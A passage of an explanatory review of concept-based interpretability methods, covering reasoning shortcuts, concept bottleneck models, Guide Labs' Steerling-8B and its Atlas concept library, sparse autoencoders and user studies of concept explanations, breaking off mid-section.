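A toy version of the addition task makes the remedies easy to compare. The training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and the network classifies each image separately. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 ways of assigning digits to the four kinds of image fit the data. One of them maps images of 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 4, 1, 3 and 6.

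| Added to the two sums | Extra cost | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 60 |
| Reconstructing the images | a second network | 36 |
| Whether the first digit is larger | one more answer per pair | 15 |
| A label for the 5 | one concept label | 6 |
| The product | one more answer per pair | 4 |
| The product and which is larger | two more answers per pair | 1 |
| Labels for the 5 and the 3 | two concept labels | 1 |
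| The sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | two more examples | 1 |

These counts assume that the network treats all images of the same digit alike.

*Concept labels* are the most direct remedy. In the toy task, two labels are enough because the sums determine the other digits. But in the worst case, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong, so the labels have to cover every combination, which means over a million for 20 yes-or-no concepts.

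Prototypes reduce the number of labels needed to learn concepts. The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) averages the representations of a few labelled examples per concept and assigns new images to the nearest average. If the concepts form separate clusters, this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses only one labelled example per concept.

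*Training on several tasks* requires more output labels but no concept labels, and its effect depends on the choice of tasks. In the toy example, sums and products together leave four possible assignments, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products. Marconato and colleagues state that only the intended assignment remains, but ruling out the other three requires a task that depends on the order of the numbers.

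*Reconstruction* makes the network rebuild the image from its predicted concepts. It needs no labels, and it excludes assignments that read two different digits as the same one, because the network cannot rebuild two different images from a single digit. It does not exclude assignments that shuffle the digits. Rebuilding a street scene from "pedestrian" and "red light" is also far harder than drawing a digit.

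*Architectural separation* takes little extra work when the input comes in separate pieces, as digit images do. In a dashcam picture, someone has to mark the objects or use a detector to find them, and the detector makes mistakes. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, instead restrict the link between the network and the rules by tying each network output to exactly one logical statement. This reduced shortcuts on several handwritten-digit tasks.

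The evidence is weakest for real driving scenes, where mistakes are most dangerous. In Marconato and colleagues' overview of published results, concept labels and prototypes prevented all shortcuts on arithmetic and artificial scenes, but neither prevented all of them on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam pictures. The overview lists no BDD-OIA results for training on several tasks, reconstruction or separation.

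### Reporting uncertainty about the concepts

When a shortcut can't be removed, a model can at least warn its users. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) defines the ideal as a model that gives equal probability to all concept combinations that the training data does not distinguish.

Many neuro-symbolic predictors cannot split their probability between just two readings of an image, because they predict each concept independently. Suppose that, for a picture of a pedestrian, the model should give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each. If it instead gives each concept an independent probability of 0.5, "neither" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the car has a 25 percent probability of "go". Training penalises this, so the network becomes confident in one of the two readings.

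The *bears* method trains several networks and rewards them for disagreeing about concepts while giving correct outputs. One network may label the pedestrian correctly while another labels it a red light. Both derive "stop" with certainty, so their average does too, but it gives each concept a probability of 0.5. If all the networks agree on green lights, the model stays confident about those. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, achieves similar or better results with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones.

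These methods don't remove the shortcut, and networks that agree may all be wrong in the same way. In practice, the methods help reduce the number of labels needed. A developer can ask people to label the most uncertain concepts first, which worked better in experiments than relying on an ordinary predictor's uncertainty.

### When the head is learned too

A bottleneck model also learns its head, so it can go wrong in more ways. Bortolotti and colleagues use the term *joint reasoning shortcut* for a model whose outputs on the training data are correct even though its concepts, its head or both differ from what was intended. They don't count harmless renaming. For example, a network trained without concept labels might use its first variable for the second digit. If the head takes this into account, a person can match the variables to the digits afterwards.

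In the odd-or-even task with a small range of digits, they report 64 shortcuts when the rules are fixed and about 100,000 when the head is learned. They also prove that any model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and head under two conditions. The task must have no joint shortcuts that map each combination to a single other one, and the head must never gain by spreading probability over combinations with different outputs.

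To see what this means for new inputs, the researchers trained a bottleneck on the odd-or-even task without any pairs that had an even digit followed by an odd one. A network can solve the remaining cases by mapping even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtracting the second value from the first. This gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one and 0 for two of the same kind, but −1 for the missing pairs.

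| Supervision in training | F1, familiar pairs | F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Also true digits as examples for the head | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Also concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels alone were not enough, because they fix what the concepts mean but the head can still combine them wrongly. Reconstruction, spreading predictions over more concepts, and training on altered copies of the images did not improve the concepts or the head in the standard odd-or-even task. Training on altered copies did stop the network from merging digits.

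### Building in known relations between concepts

A designer who can't write a complete rule may still know which concepts matter for which class. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) build such knowledge into a model called CREAM. It learns from concept labels, like an ordinary bottleneck, but the designer also draws a graph of permitted connections. For pictures of clothing, "clothes" leads to "tops", and "tops" leads to the classes T-shirt, pullover and shirt. The model sets every connection outside the graph to zero. It also makes the values of mutually exclusive concepts add up to 1. In description logic, the constraint that nothing is both clothes and goods is written Clothes ⊓ Goods ⊑ ⊥, where ⊥ is the empty class.

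The graph does not specify how a concept affects a class, and it may be incomplete. CREAM can therefore add a *side-channel* of unnamed neurons, as the hybrid models in the previous section do. Training randomly switches this channel off so that the model learns to rely on the concepts where it can.

The researchers tested two versions of the clothing task, one with only eight concepts and one with three more about seasons. They also used the CUB birds and a task of detecting smiles from seven facial features. The table gives accuracy in percent:

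| Model | Clothing, 8 concepts | Clothing, 11 concepts | Birds | Smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | 92.7 | 92.7 | 74.9 | 78.5 |
| Linear head on true concepts | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 91.2 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 79.3 |
| CREAM without side-channel | 57.1 | 92.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| CREAM with side-channel | 92.4 | 92.4 | 72.9 | 80.9 |

With eight concepts, the ordinary bottleneck is 31 points more accurate than the true concepts allow, so it must be leaking information. CREAM without the side-channel stays below that limit, and restricting the connections from concepts to classes was enough to keep it there. Restricting only the connections among concepts left accuracy at 90.3 percent, or 67.6 percent when mutually exclusive concepts also had to compete.

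With its built-in relations, CREAM was about one point less accurate on the birds than the ordinary bottleneck, but it predicted concepts better, with 86.8 percent correct compared with 80.9. A model that predicts concepts one after another got 94.2 percent of them correct but was less accurate on species. CREAM took between one and two and a half times as long to train as the ordinary bottleneck, much less than most of the other models with relations between concepts.

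The side-channel restores the missing accuracy on the eight-concept task, but the information it adds has no named concepts attached. Kalampalikis and colleagues use a method based on Shapley values to measure how much the concepts contribute to the model's predictions, and require a share above one half. A model can meet this requirement overall and still depend on the side-channel for particular classes. For example, the concept "tops" cannot distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, so a user who asks why the model chose "pullover" can trace the decision only to "tops".

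## Can language models be built around named concepts?

A bird classifier gives one answer per photograph, and 112 concepts are often enough for that. A language model predicts every token (a word or part of one), so it makes hundreds of predictions per page. The same model may write about tax law, recipes and computer code, and no short list of concepts covers all of these. Concepts also seldom correspond to single tokens. For example, "ranked-choice voting" takes several tokens, and a sarcastic tone belongs to a whole passage.

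### Short lists and unnamed channels

In 2025, Sun and colleagues adapted the concept bottleneck to language models in a design called CB-LLM. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classifies it as a hybrid because it adds an unlabelled channel to the named concepts. Sun and colleagues used adversarial training to stop this channel from duplicating the concepts. One part of the system is trained to predict the concepts from the unlabelled channel, and the model is trained to make those predictions fail.

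The concept lists were short. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), those for news consisted of categories such as world, sport, business and technology. With such a list, a user can see or change whether a text is about sport, but cannot see why the model chose one word over another within a match report.

Other designs don't use labels. Backpack language models, which Gao and colleagues also review, give each word several fixed vectors for its different senses and predict the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. Codebook Features replaces a model's inner representation with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list. In both designs, a person can inspect the vectors but has to work out what they mean. Results for Codebook Features come only from fairly small models.

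### Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models. They tried to make the list of named concepts long enough for general text. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has eight billion parameters, and its concepts come from a labelling system called Atlas, which works as follows:

1. Sample 6.6 million documents (web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions with answers) and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each.
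2. Have a language model, Mistral Small 3.1, write 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose and tone. This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
3. Group tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discard about 17,000 incoherent ones. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, belong in one cluster.
4. Have the same language model write a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, then merge near-duplicates.
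5. Train a smaller model on 2.3 million labelled chunks, and use it to label the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The final list has 33,732 entries. About 130 come from lists the researchers wrote themselves, mostly for tone and for references to demographic groups. The researchers also placed the concepts in a hierarchy based on the Library of Congress's book classification, where science accounts for 38 percent. They used this hierarchy to check coverage and draw samples. The model doesn't use it to make predictions, so Atlas is closer to a very long word list than to an ontology that supports reasoning.

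Mistral Small also rated how relevant the labels were to their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means that a concept is weakly present and 3 that it is moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, and the labels from the smaller model in step 5 averaged 2.94. Many of the labels that Steerling-8B learned from are therefore only loosely related to the text. A language model may rate its own tags and names too highly, but people who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

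### Would people choose the same names?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest *lift*:

lift(*w*, *c*) = P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*).

Lift is the frequency of the word *w* in chunks labelled with the concept *c*, divided by its frequency in all chunks. If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2 percent of the words in chunks about football and 0.001 percent of all words, its lift is 200.

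Nine people saw only these lists and tried to name each concept. In 55 percent of their responses they found a recognisable concept, and in 17 percent they considered the list incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Mean fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
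| A nearby concept in the hierarchy | 2.08 |

People found the Atlas names at least as good as human ones. The study is small for a library of this size, and Madsen and colleagues say that it validates the naming method, not each concept. It also tests the names against words from the labelled corpus, so it does not show whether Steerling-8B learned to use "football" in the sense people gave it.

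### An exact sum

Steerling-8B is a *diffusion* language model. In training, the researchers replace random tokens with a mask, and the model learns to restore them. To generate text, it starts from a block of 64 masks and fills them in step by step before moving on to the next block.

At each position, 32 layers compute a representation *h* of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model multiplies *h* by a vector *W* for each token in its vocabulary to get that token's score. The concept layer first divides *h* into three parts:

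*h* = *n* + *u* + *r*.

The first part, *n*, comes from the named concepts. Each has a learned direction, which the model multiplies by a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the concept is present, and *n* is the sum of the results. The model computes *u* in the same way from 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The residual *r* is whatever remains. Because the final step is linear, the score divides in the same way:

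score = *n* · *W* + *u* · *W* + *r* · *W*.

Suppose *h* is (3, 2) and *W* for the token "goal" is (1, 2), so the score is 3 + 4 = 7. With one named and one unlabelled concept, the split might be:

| Part | Calculation | Vector | Contribution to "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named: "football" | 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 |
| Unlabelled concept | 0.5 × (2, 3) | (1, 1.5) | 4.0 |
| Residual | the remainder | (0.2, 0.5) | 1.2 |
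| Total | | (3, 2) | 7.0 |

This split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, but only because the residual is defined as the remainder. If we replace the football vector with an arbitrary one, such as (0, 1), the residual becomes (2, −0.5). The contributions are then 2, 4 and 1, which again add up to 7. One could split the scores of any ordinary language model this way, using random directions with random names.

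What makes the split informative, if anything does, is the training. Besides the usual loss for predicting tokens, Madsen and colleagues use three others:

- The *concept loss* compares the named concepts with the Atlas labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model combines its values for the tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78.
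- The *reconstruction loss* trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce the part of *h* that the correct named concepts leave over.
- The *independence loss* penalises linear overlap between the named and unlabelled parts.

Training also switches the residual off at random so the model learns to work without it. Early in training, the researchers often replaced the predicted concept values with the Atlas labels, partly to prevent leakage. They phased this out before the end of training because no labels are available when people use the model. From then on, the token loss could again push extra information into the concept values. None of the four interpretability measures they report would detect such leakage.

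### How much passes through named concepts?

To show that the residual does not do most of the work, Madsen and colleagues measure *concept contribution*:

(|*n* · *W*| + |*u* · *W*|) / (|*n* · *W*| + |*u* · *W*| + |*r* · *W*|).

In the example, this is 5.8/7.0, or 83 percent. Steerling-8B averaged 87.6 percent before the researchers trained it to follow instructions and 89.3 percent afterwards. Since these figures combine named and unlabelled concepts, they don't show how much of a prediction a person can read. The measure also ignores whether contributions cancel out. All three of the following invented predictions have a concept contribution of 89.3 percent:

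| Named | Unlabelled | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 8.4 |
| 3.5 | −4.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Named concepts supply more than a third of the score in the top row and about 5 percent in the middle row. In the bottom row, the two kinds of concept nearly cancel each other out, and the score is positive only because of the residual.

The model's design suggests that the unlabelled share is large. The model has three times as many unlabelled concepts as named ones. For each token, it uses up to 128 unlabelled concepts and up to 32 named ones, and the reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to capture what the named ones miss. The weights have been public since February 2026, so other researchers could measure the named share directly.

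People can understand some of the unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters. But someone had to find these meanings after training, so the names are post-hoc explanations.

The residual was added later. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a design whose final step received only the named and unlabelled parts. This design is a bottleneck, because any information that neither part captures is lost. When Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs on a smaller model, training without the residual cut accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, from about 36 to 31 percent. They therefore kept the residual, so the complete *h*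 now reaches the final step.

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence that the concepts matter than the exact sum is, because removing the residual changes the computation. It doesn't show how much the named concepts contribute compared with the unlabelled ones. Testing that would require also removing the unlabelled concepts and measuring how much of the model's ability remained.

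### Does the cost grow with scale?

Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer, in sizes from 10 million to 5 billion parameters. They fitted curves relating the best achievable loss to the amount of computation. For next-token models, ten times more computation lowered the loss by about 13 percent without the concept layer and 15 percent with it. For diffusion models, it lowered the loss by about 11 percent without the layer and 15 percent with it.

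Madsen and colleagues conclude from these curves that the concept layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount. This is more cautious than the literal reading, in which the layer becomes an advantage at large scale. The layer makes up about 89 percent of all parameters in the smallest models, compared with about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. This large share probably limits the smallest models' performance, so the improvement with size looks steeper than it is.

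The researchers describe the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computation, but the training budgets in the comparison between models with and without concepts ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times more than the largest of these budgets, but there is no ordinary model of the same size to compare it with. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72. This shows that models with concept layers scale predictably, but it doesn't show that they perform as well as ordinary ones.

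The researchers compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times more computation, rather than with a twin. The table gives average benchmark scores in percent. The two columns use different sets of tests, so a model's scores can't be compared across them.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
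| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model's score is 11 percent below the average of the others, close to the "approximately 10%" that Madsen and colleagues report. For the instruction-trained version, which most people would use, the gap is 26 percent. Differences in data and computation could account for much of this, so the table doesn't show how much the concept layer itself lowers the scores. The other models all date from 2023 to 2025 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

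The researchers also found that all four interpretability measures improved with scale. Larger models, for example, detected concepts better and relied less on the residual. But instruction training raised the independence loss from 1.5 to 2.9, so the named and unlabelled parts overlapped more in the final model.

### Do the names fit, and what lies below them?

A concept's name is right only if the concept becomes active in the right places and has the right effect on the output. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B detects its named concepts with an AUC of 96.2 percent, so it nearly always ranks text with a concept's label above text without it. However, the labels come from Atlas and are imprecise.

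To check each concept's effect, Madsen and colleagues took the tokens whose scores its direction raises most and had the language model Mistral Small rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.8 out of 5, where 3 means that some tokens fit but many don't and 4 means that most fit, so many of the names are roughly right. People did not rate these directions, and the test leaves out the tokens that a concept makes less likely.

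The direction for "academic and commercial publishing" also lowers the scores of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". If a user suppresses the concept by subtracting its direction, these tokens become more likely. For example, if the direction adds 2 to the score of "publisher" and takes 1 from the score of "problem", subtracting it lowers "publisher" by 2 and raises "problem" by 1. Madsen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting only the direction's positive effects, but the concept still lowers the scores of unrelated tokens whenever it is active in normal use.

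The concept layer also explains only the last step of the computation. If the model writes that a patient needs dialysis, the split may show a large contribution from "kidney disease". It doesn't show how the 32 layers below produced that concept, whether from the patient's blood test or from a misread word. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the entire model understandable.

They fall back on integrated gradients for the step from prompt to output, with the mask as the baseline. This is a better baseline than most models offer because Steerling-8B learned in training to treat the mask as missing information. However, the calculation still uses mixtures of mask and word that did not occur in training.

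### Steering with built-in concepts

If a model uses a concept's direction in its computation, adding more of that direction should make it write about the concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 random concepts. Mistral Small gave each resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly the concept appeared and one for writing quality. They combined the scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

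| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept's name and description in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, first version of the model | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the first version, steering produced the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it made the writing worse. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed. Madsen and colleagues explain that the model had never encountered such a push in training. They then trained it to respond, rewarding it when the pushed concept became active and when the output favoured words with a high lift for that concept. In a separate test that isolated its effect, this training raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19.

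Even then, steering was no better overall than asking the first version for the concept in the prompt. More importantly for explanation, the model needed special training before it responded well to its own concept directions. The later results show that a model can learn to respond to a concept control, but they are weaker evidence that it relied on these concepts in the same way before anyone adjusted them.

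Guide Labs designed the model, the measures and the tests, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It announced a platform built on Steerling-8B in *Introducing Clarity* (June 2026).

### Sparse autoencoders

The post-hoc alternative is to look for concepts in a finished language model, most often with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the model's representations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the basic equations. An encoder turns a representation *x* into a list of activations *a*, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from them:

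*a* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*_d*a* + *b*_d.

Here σ is a non-linear function, and the weights *W* and offsets *b* are learned. The list *a* is longer than *x*, and training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most entries of *a* at or near zero. Each entry of *a* is a *feature*, with its own direction in the decoder.

Suppose *x* is (3, 2), and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). It could rebuild *x* as 3 times the first direction plus 2 times the second, for total activations of 5. It could also use 1 times the first plus 2.83 times the third, for a total of 3.83. A penalty on the total favours the second solution. If the third direction corresponds to something that often occurs in text, such as mentions of dogs, its feature may be easy to interpret.

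The features start without names. A common way to name one is to collect the text that activates it most and have a language model describe what the passages share. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing such features, hosts a set of 131,072 from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash named one of them "Steelers (football team)". Anyone relying on this name has to check it on new text, as with the neuron labels from concept induction.

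Steerling-8B differs from an autoencoder mainly in that it learned its language ability and its concepts together, with labels for some of the concepts. Gao and colleagues contrast designs whose concepts are part of the computation with autoencoders, which have the weakness of reconstructing the representation only approximately. For Steerling-8B, this contrast is smaller than it seems, because adding the reconstruction error as an extra term makes the autoencoder's sum exact too. That term plays the same role as Steerling-8B's residual.

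Sparse autoencoders have produced some striking results. Researchers have found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, for emotional states and for behaviour relevant to safety, and larger autoencoders recover more and finer features. But evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on what the features represent:

- Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that only a fraction of features reappear when researchers retrain an autoencoder from a different random start. Gerasimov and colleagues found in 2026 that the reproducible ones are concentrated in a relatively small group that matters most to the model's function. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, reports both results.
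- Korznikov and colleagues found in 2026 that partly random autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones at detecting concepts and at some kinds of editing, according to Madsen and colleagues.
- In a 2025 steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, which Madsen and colleagues also followed for their own tests, even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

Some features may still be meaningful despite these findings. A feature that reappears in each training run and changes the output when someone edits it has much better support than one with only a plausible name. But a catalogue of 131,072 named features doesn't show which ones meet that standard.

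### The case for designing concepts in

Shani argues that, because of this instability, developers should build concepts into language models instead of searching for them later. They can do so at several stages, for example by training a model to predict a shared meaning instead of one particular wording, adding a concept layer, or connecting the model to a knowledge graph. The concepts can come from the model or from an outside source such as an ontology. Outside concepts are easier for people to understand, but fixing them too early may prevent the model from learning distinctions it otherwise would.

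A fixed list solves part of the stability problem. Every training run of Steerling-8B would have a concept called "football", whereas two autoencoders may not share a feature for it. But the direction behind the name and its contribution to a given sentence could still vary between runs. Shani notes that researchers have tested stability mainly for post-hoc methods, and that extending such tests to concept bottlenecks remains an open problem. There is no shared benchmark for comparing built-in concepts with those found afterwards.

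Atlas also lacks the relations that an ontology can express. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same concepts. A model like Steerling-8B adds its concepts together, so it has to represent who bit whom outside the named concepts, such as in the unlabelled concepts or the residual.

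## How do these explanations compare with feature attribution in practice?

Steerling-8B needed a large labelled corpus to learn its named concepts, whereas integrated gradients need only a baseline. Most other concept-based explanations also require more preparation than feature attribution:

| Method | What someone must supply | What becomes visible | Must the model change? | Typical way it misleads |
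|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | An input, and often a baseline | Which pixels, words or columns mattered | No | The viewer guesses wrongly which property of the highlighted region mattered |
| Concept tests | Examples with and without the concept, or a way to edit it | How the output responds to one chosen concept | No | The concept's vector stands for something that accompanies the concept |
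| Ontology-based labels | Annotated inputs and an ontology | A name for what activates a neuron | No | The name fits, but the network doesn't use the neuron |
| Knowledge-graph surrogates | A graph or ontology linked to the data | Rules or a decision tree in the terms of the field | No, a second model imitates it | The surrogate gives the same answers for different reasons |
| Additive and rule models | Columns with a clear meaning | Curves, thresholds and rules | Yes, they replace it | The reader takes a correlation for a cause |
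| Bottlenecks | A concept list, and labels from people or other models | Concept values and their weights | Yes, it needs a new head or new training | A value carries more than its name covers, or detects something else |

### What a concept list leaves out

Suppose one photographer took 90 percent of the Savannah sparrow pictures in a training set and added a watermark to each. No other pictures, including those of Le Conte's sparrows, have the watermark, and the classifier learns to look only at it. An analyst tries to explain this classifier with the six sparrow properties from the first section. If both species are equally common, the rule "Savannah sparrow if the chest is striped" agrees with the classifier on 95 percent of the pictures. The analyst would probably accept the rule because of this agreement, even though the classifier uses only the watermark.

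A heat map doesn't need a list of concepts. If a model relied on a watermark in the corner of a picture, Grad-CAM would probably highlight that corner, and the analyst could cover the mark to see whether the prediction changed. A concept test could also detect the problem, but only if someone had thought to add "watermark" to the list. However, heat maps can't locate a property of the whole image, such as a sepia tone, and the analyst still has to look at pictures that contain the mark and realise that it's irrelevant.

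The study behind the sparrow example, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had a similar gap in a second task, recognising fraudulent emails. A suspicious sender address is a strong sign of fraud, but none of the model's six concepts covered it. Bogani and colleagues therefore removed the addresses so that participants could not use a clue the model lacked. This made the experiment cleaner, but people who use such a model at work would still see the address and have to weigh it against the model's explanation.

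Concept lists and their labels also need upkeep. If new pictures come from other cameras or show other species, someone has to check whether the old concepts still apply. Sinha and Zhang (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that human labels give people more control over the concepts, but models that learn concepts without labels are easier to scale.

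### Different example pictures, different explanations

Using different pictures to define the concepts can change the explanation of the same model. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with labelled pictures from two collections, ADE20K and Pascal. One of their methods approximates the classifier's output by a weighted sum of the objects that annotators marked in each picture. For the class "hockey arena", the main concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, but plaything and road with Pascal.

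Other methods were just as sensitive. Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of 123 neurons, including one labeled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. For TCAV, the researchers trained vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors detected their concepts well, with average AUCs of 92 and 88 percent. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, even lower than in Tětková and colleagues' comparison of two picture sources. One likely reason is that the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 percent of the ADE20K pictures.

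Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend example pictures that resemble the model's training data, but they note that few large collections have concept labels. Attribution scores similarly depend on the choice of baseline, but an analyst can easily try another baseline, while a second labelled collection may not exist.

The researchers also tested whether the concepts are simple enough to explain the classes. A network is unlikely to recognise bedrooms by their beds if beds are harder for it to learn than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the features of a standard image network, and scored them as if every concept were as rare as a single class. The median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes. On the CUB bird dataset, the median was 2.3 percent for the concepts and 65.9 percent for the species. One method explained "bathroom"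 with five concepts, including "toilet" and "shower", all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms.

The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of existing features. The results still make some explanations doubtful. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it must also be using something else, perhaps the overall look of the room.

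### Are the named concepts in the picture?

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked the explanations of a post-hoc bottleneck on the CUB bird dataset. The model multiplies each concept's value by its weight for the predicted species, and the concept with the largest product counts as the most important. According to the dataset's labels, this concept was present in only 55 percent of the pictures the model classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the most important concept was "white throat".

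Some of these cases may not be errors, because a product is also positive when both factors are negative. If a white throat has a weight of −2 for redstarts and the model gives it a value of −1.5, the product is +3, because the absence of a white throat counts in favour of the species. An explanation that read "no white throat" would then be right, but a user who saw only "white throat" would misunderstand it.

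Aysel and colleagues also tested whether the model finds concepts in the right place. For each concept, they drew a heat map and checked whether the most active region contained the centre of the relevant body part. They did this for the 89 concepts that refer to a body part, with regions of three sizes. The last column below shows how often a region of that size would contain a point chosen at random:

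| Size of the region | Contains the body part's centre (%) | Random point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 of the picture | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| 1/4 of the picture | 33.4 | 25.0 |
| 1/2 of the picture | 59.0 | 50.0 |

The maps were only slightly better than random points, which are easy to beat if birds tend to be near the middle of the picture. The map for "grey leg" covered a nuthatch's whole body, and the map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around a bird's leg.

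The benchmark tested one design on one dataset. Aysel and colleagues expect that a bottleneck trained on labels for individual pictures would do better, but such labels may be too expensive to collect for other datasets. They also describe their measures as sanity checks, which do not show whether an explanation is useful.

An attacker can also manipulate the concepts in an explanation. The attacks that Sinha and Zhang review make small changes to an image that add or remove a concept without changing the predicted class. Like the classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP, these attacks matter most when whoever supplies the model or the input wants to hide something.

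### How many concepts can people use?

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well 125 people could use concept-based explanations. For each of ten pictures, participants marked which listed concepts they could see and tried to work out which of four classes the model had predicted. Three groups had lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

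| Explanation | Visible concepts recognised (%) | Model's prediction identified (%) | Median seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

For the concept groups, the third column shows how often the concepts that people marked pointed to the class the model had predicted. With longer lists, people took more time and overlooked more concepts, but did not get better at identifying the prediction. The advantage of 8 concepts over example pictures was 4.8 percentage points, less than a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. Even this small advantage may overstate the benefit of concepts, because the researchers showed only pictures for which the correct concepts led to the model's prediction.

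When participants could choose between simpler and more accurate explanations, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent wanted 64. Many published models have longer lists, such as the 112 concepts in the standard concept bottleneck model for birds. A model can still use a long list if it shows only the few concepts that matter most for a prediction, but the user then has to trust that the hidden ones add little.

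### Do concepts help people decide?

People could understand an explanation perfectly and still make no better decisions with it. Bogani and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with 705 participants. Of these, 363 classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 told Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. The researchers expected the email task to be familiar but its concepts, such as "time pressure", to be open to interpretation. The sparrow task was unfamiliar, but its concepts were easy to see.

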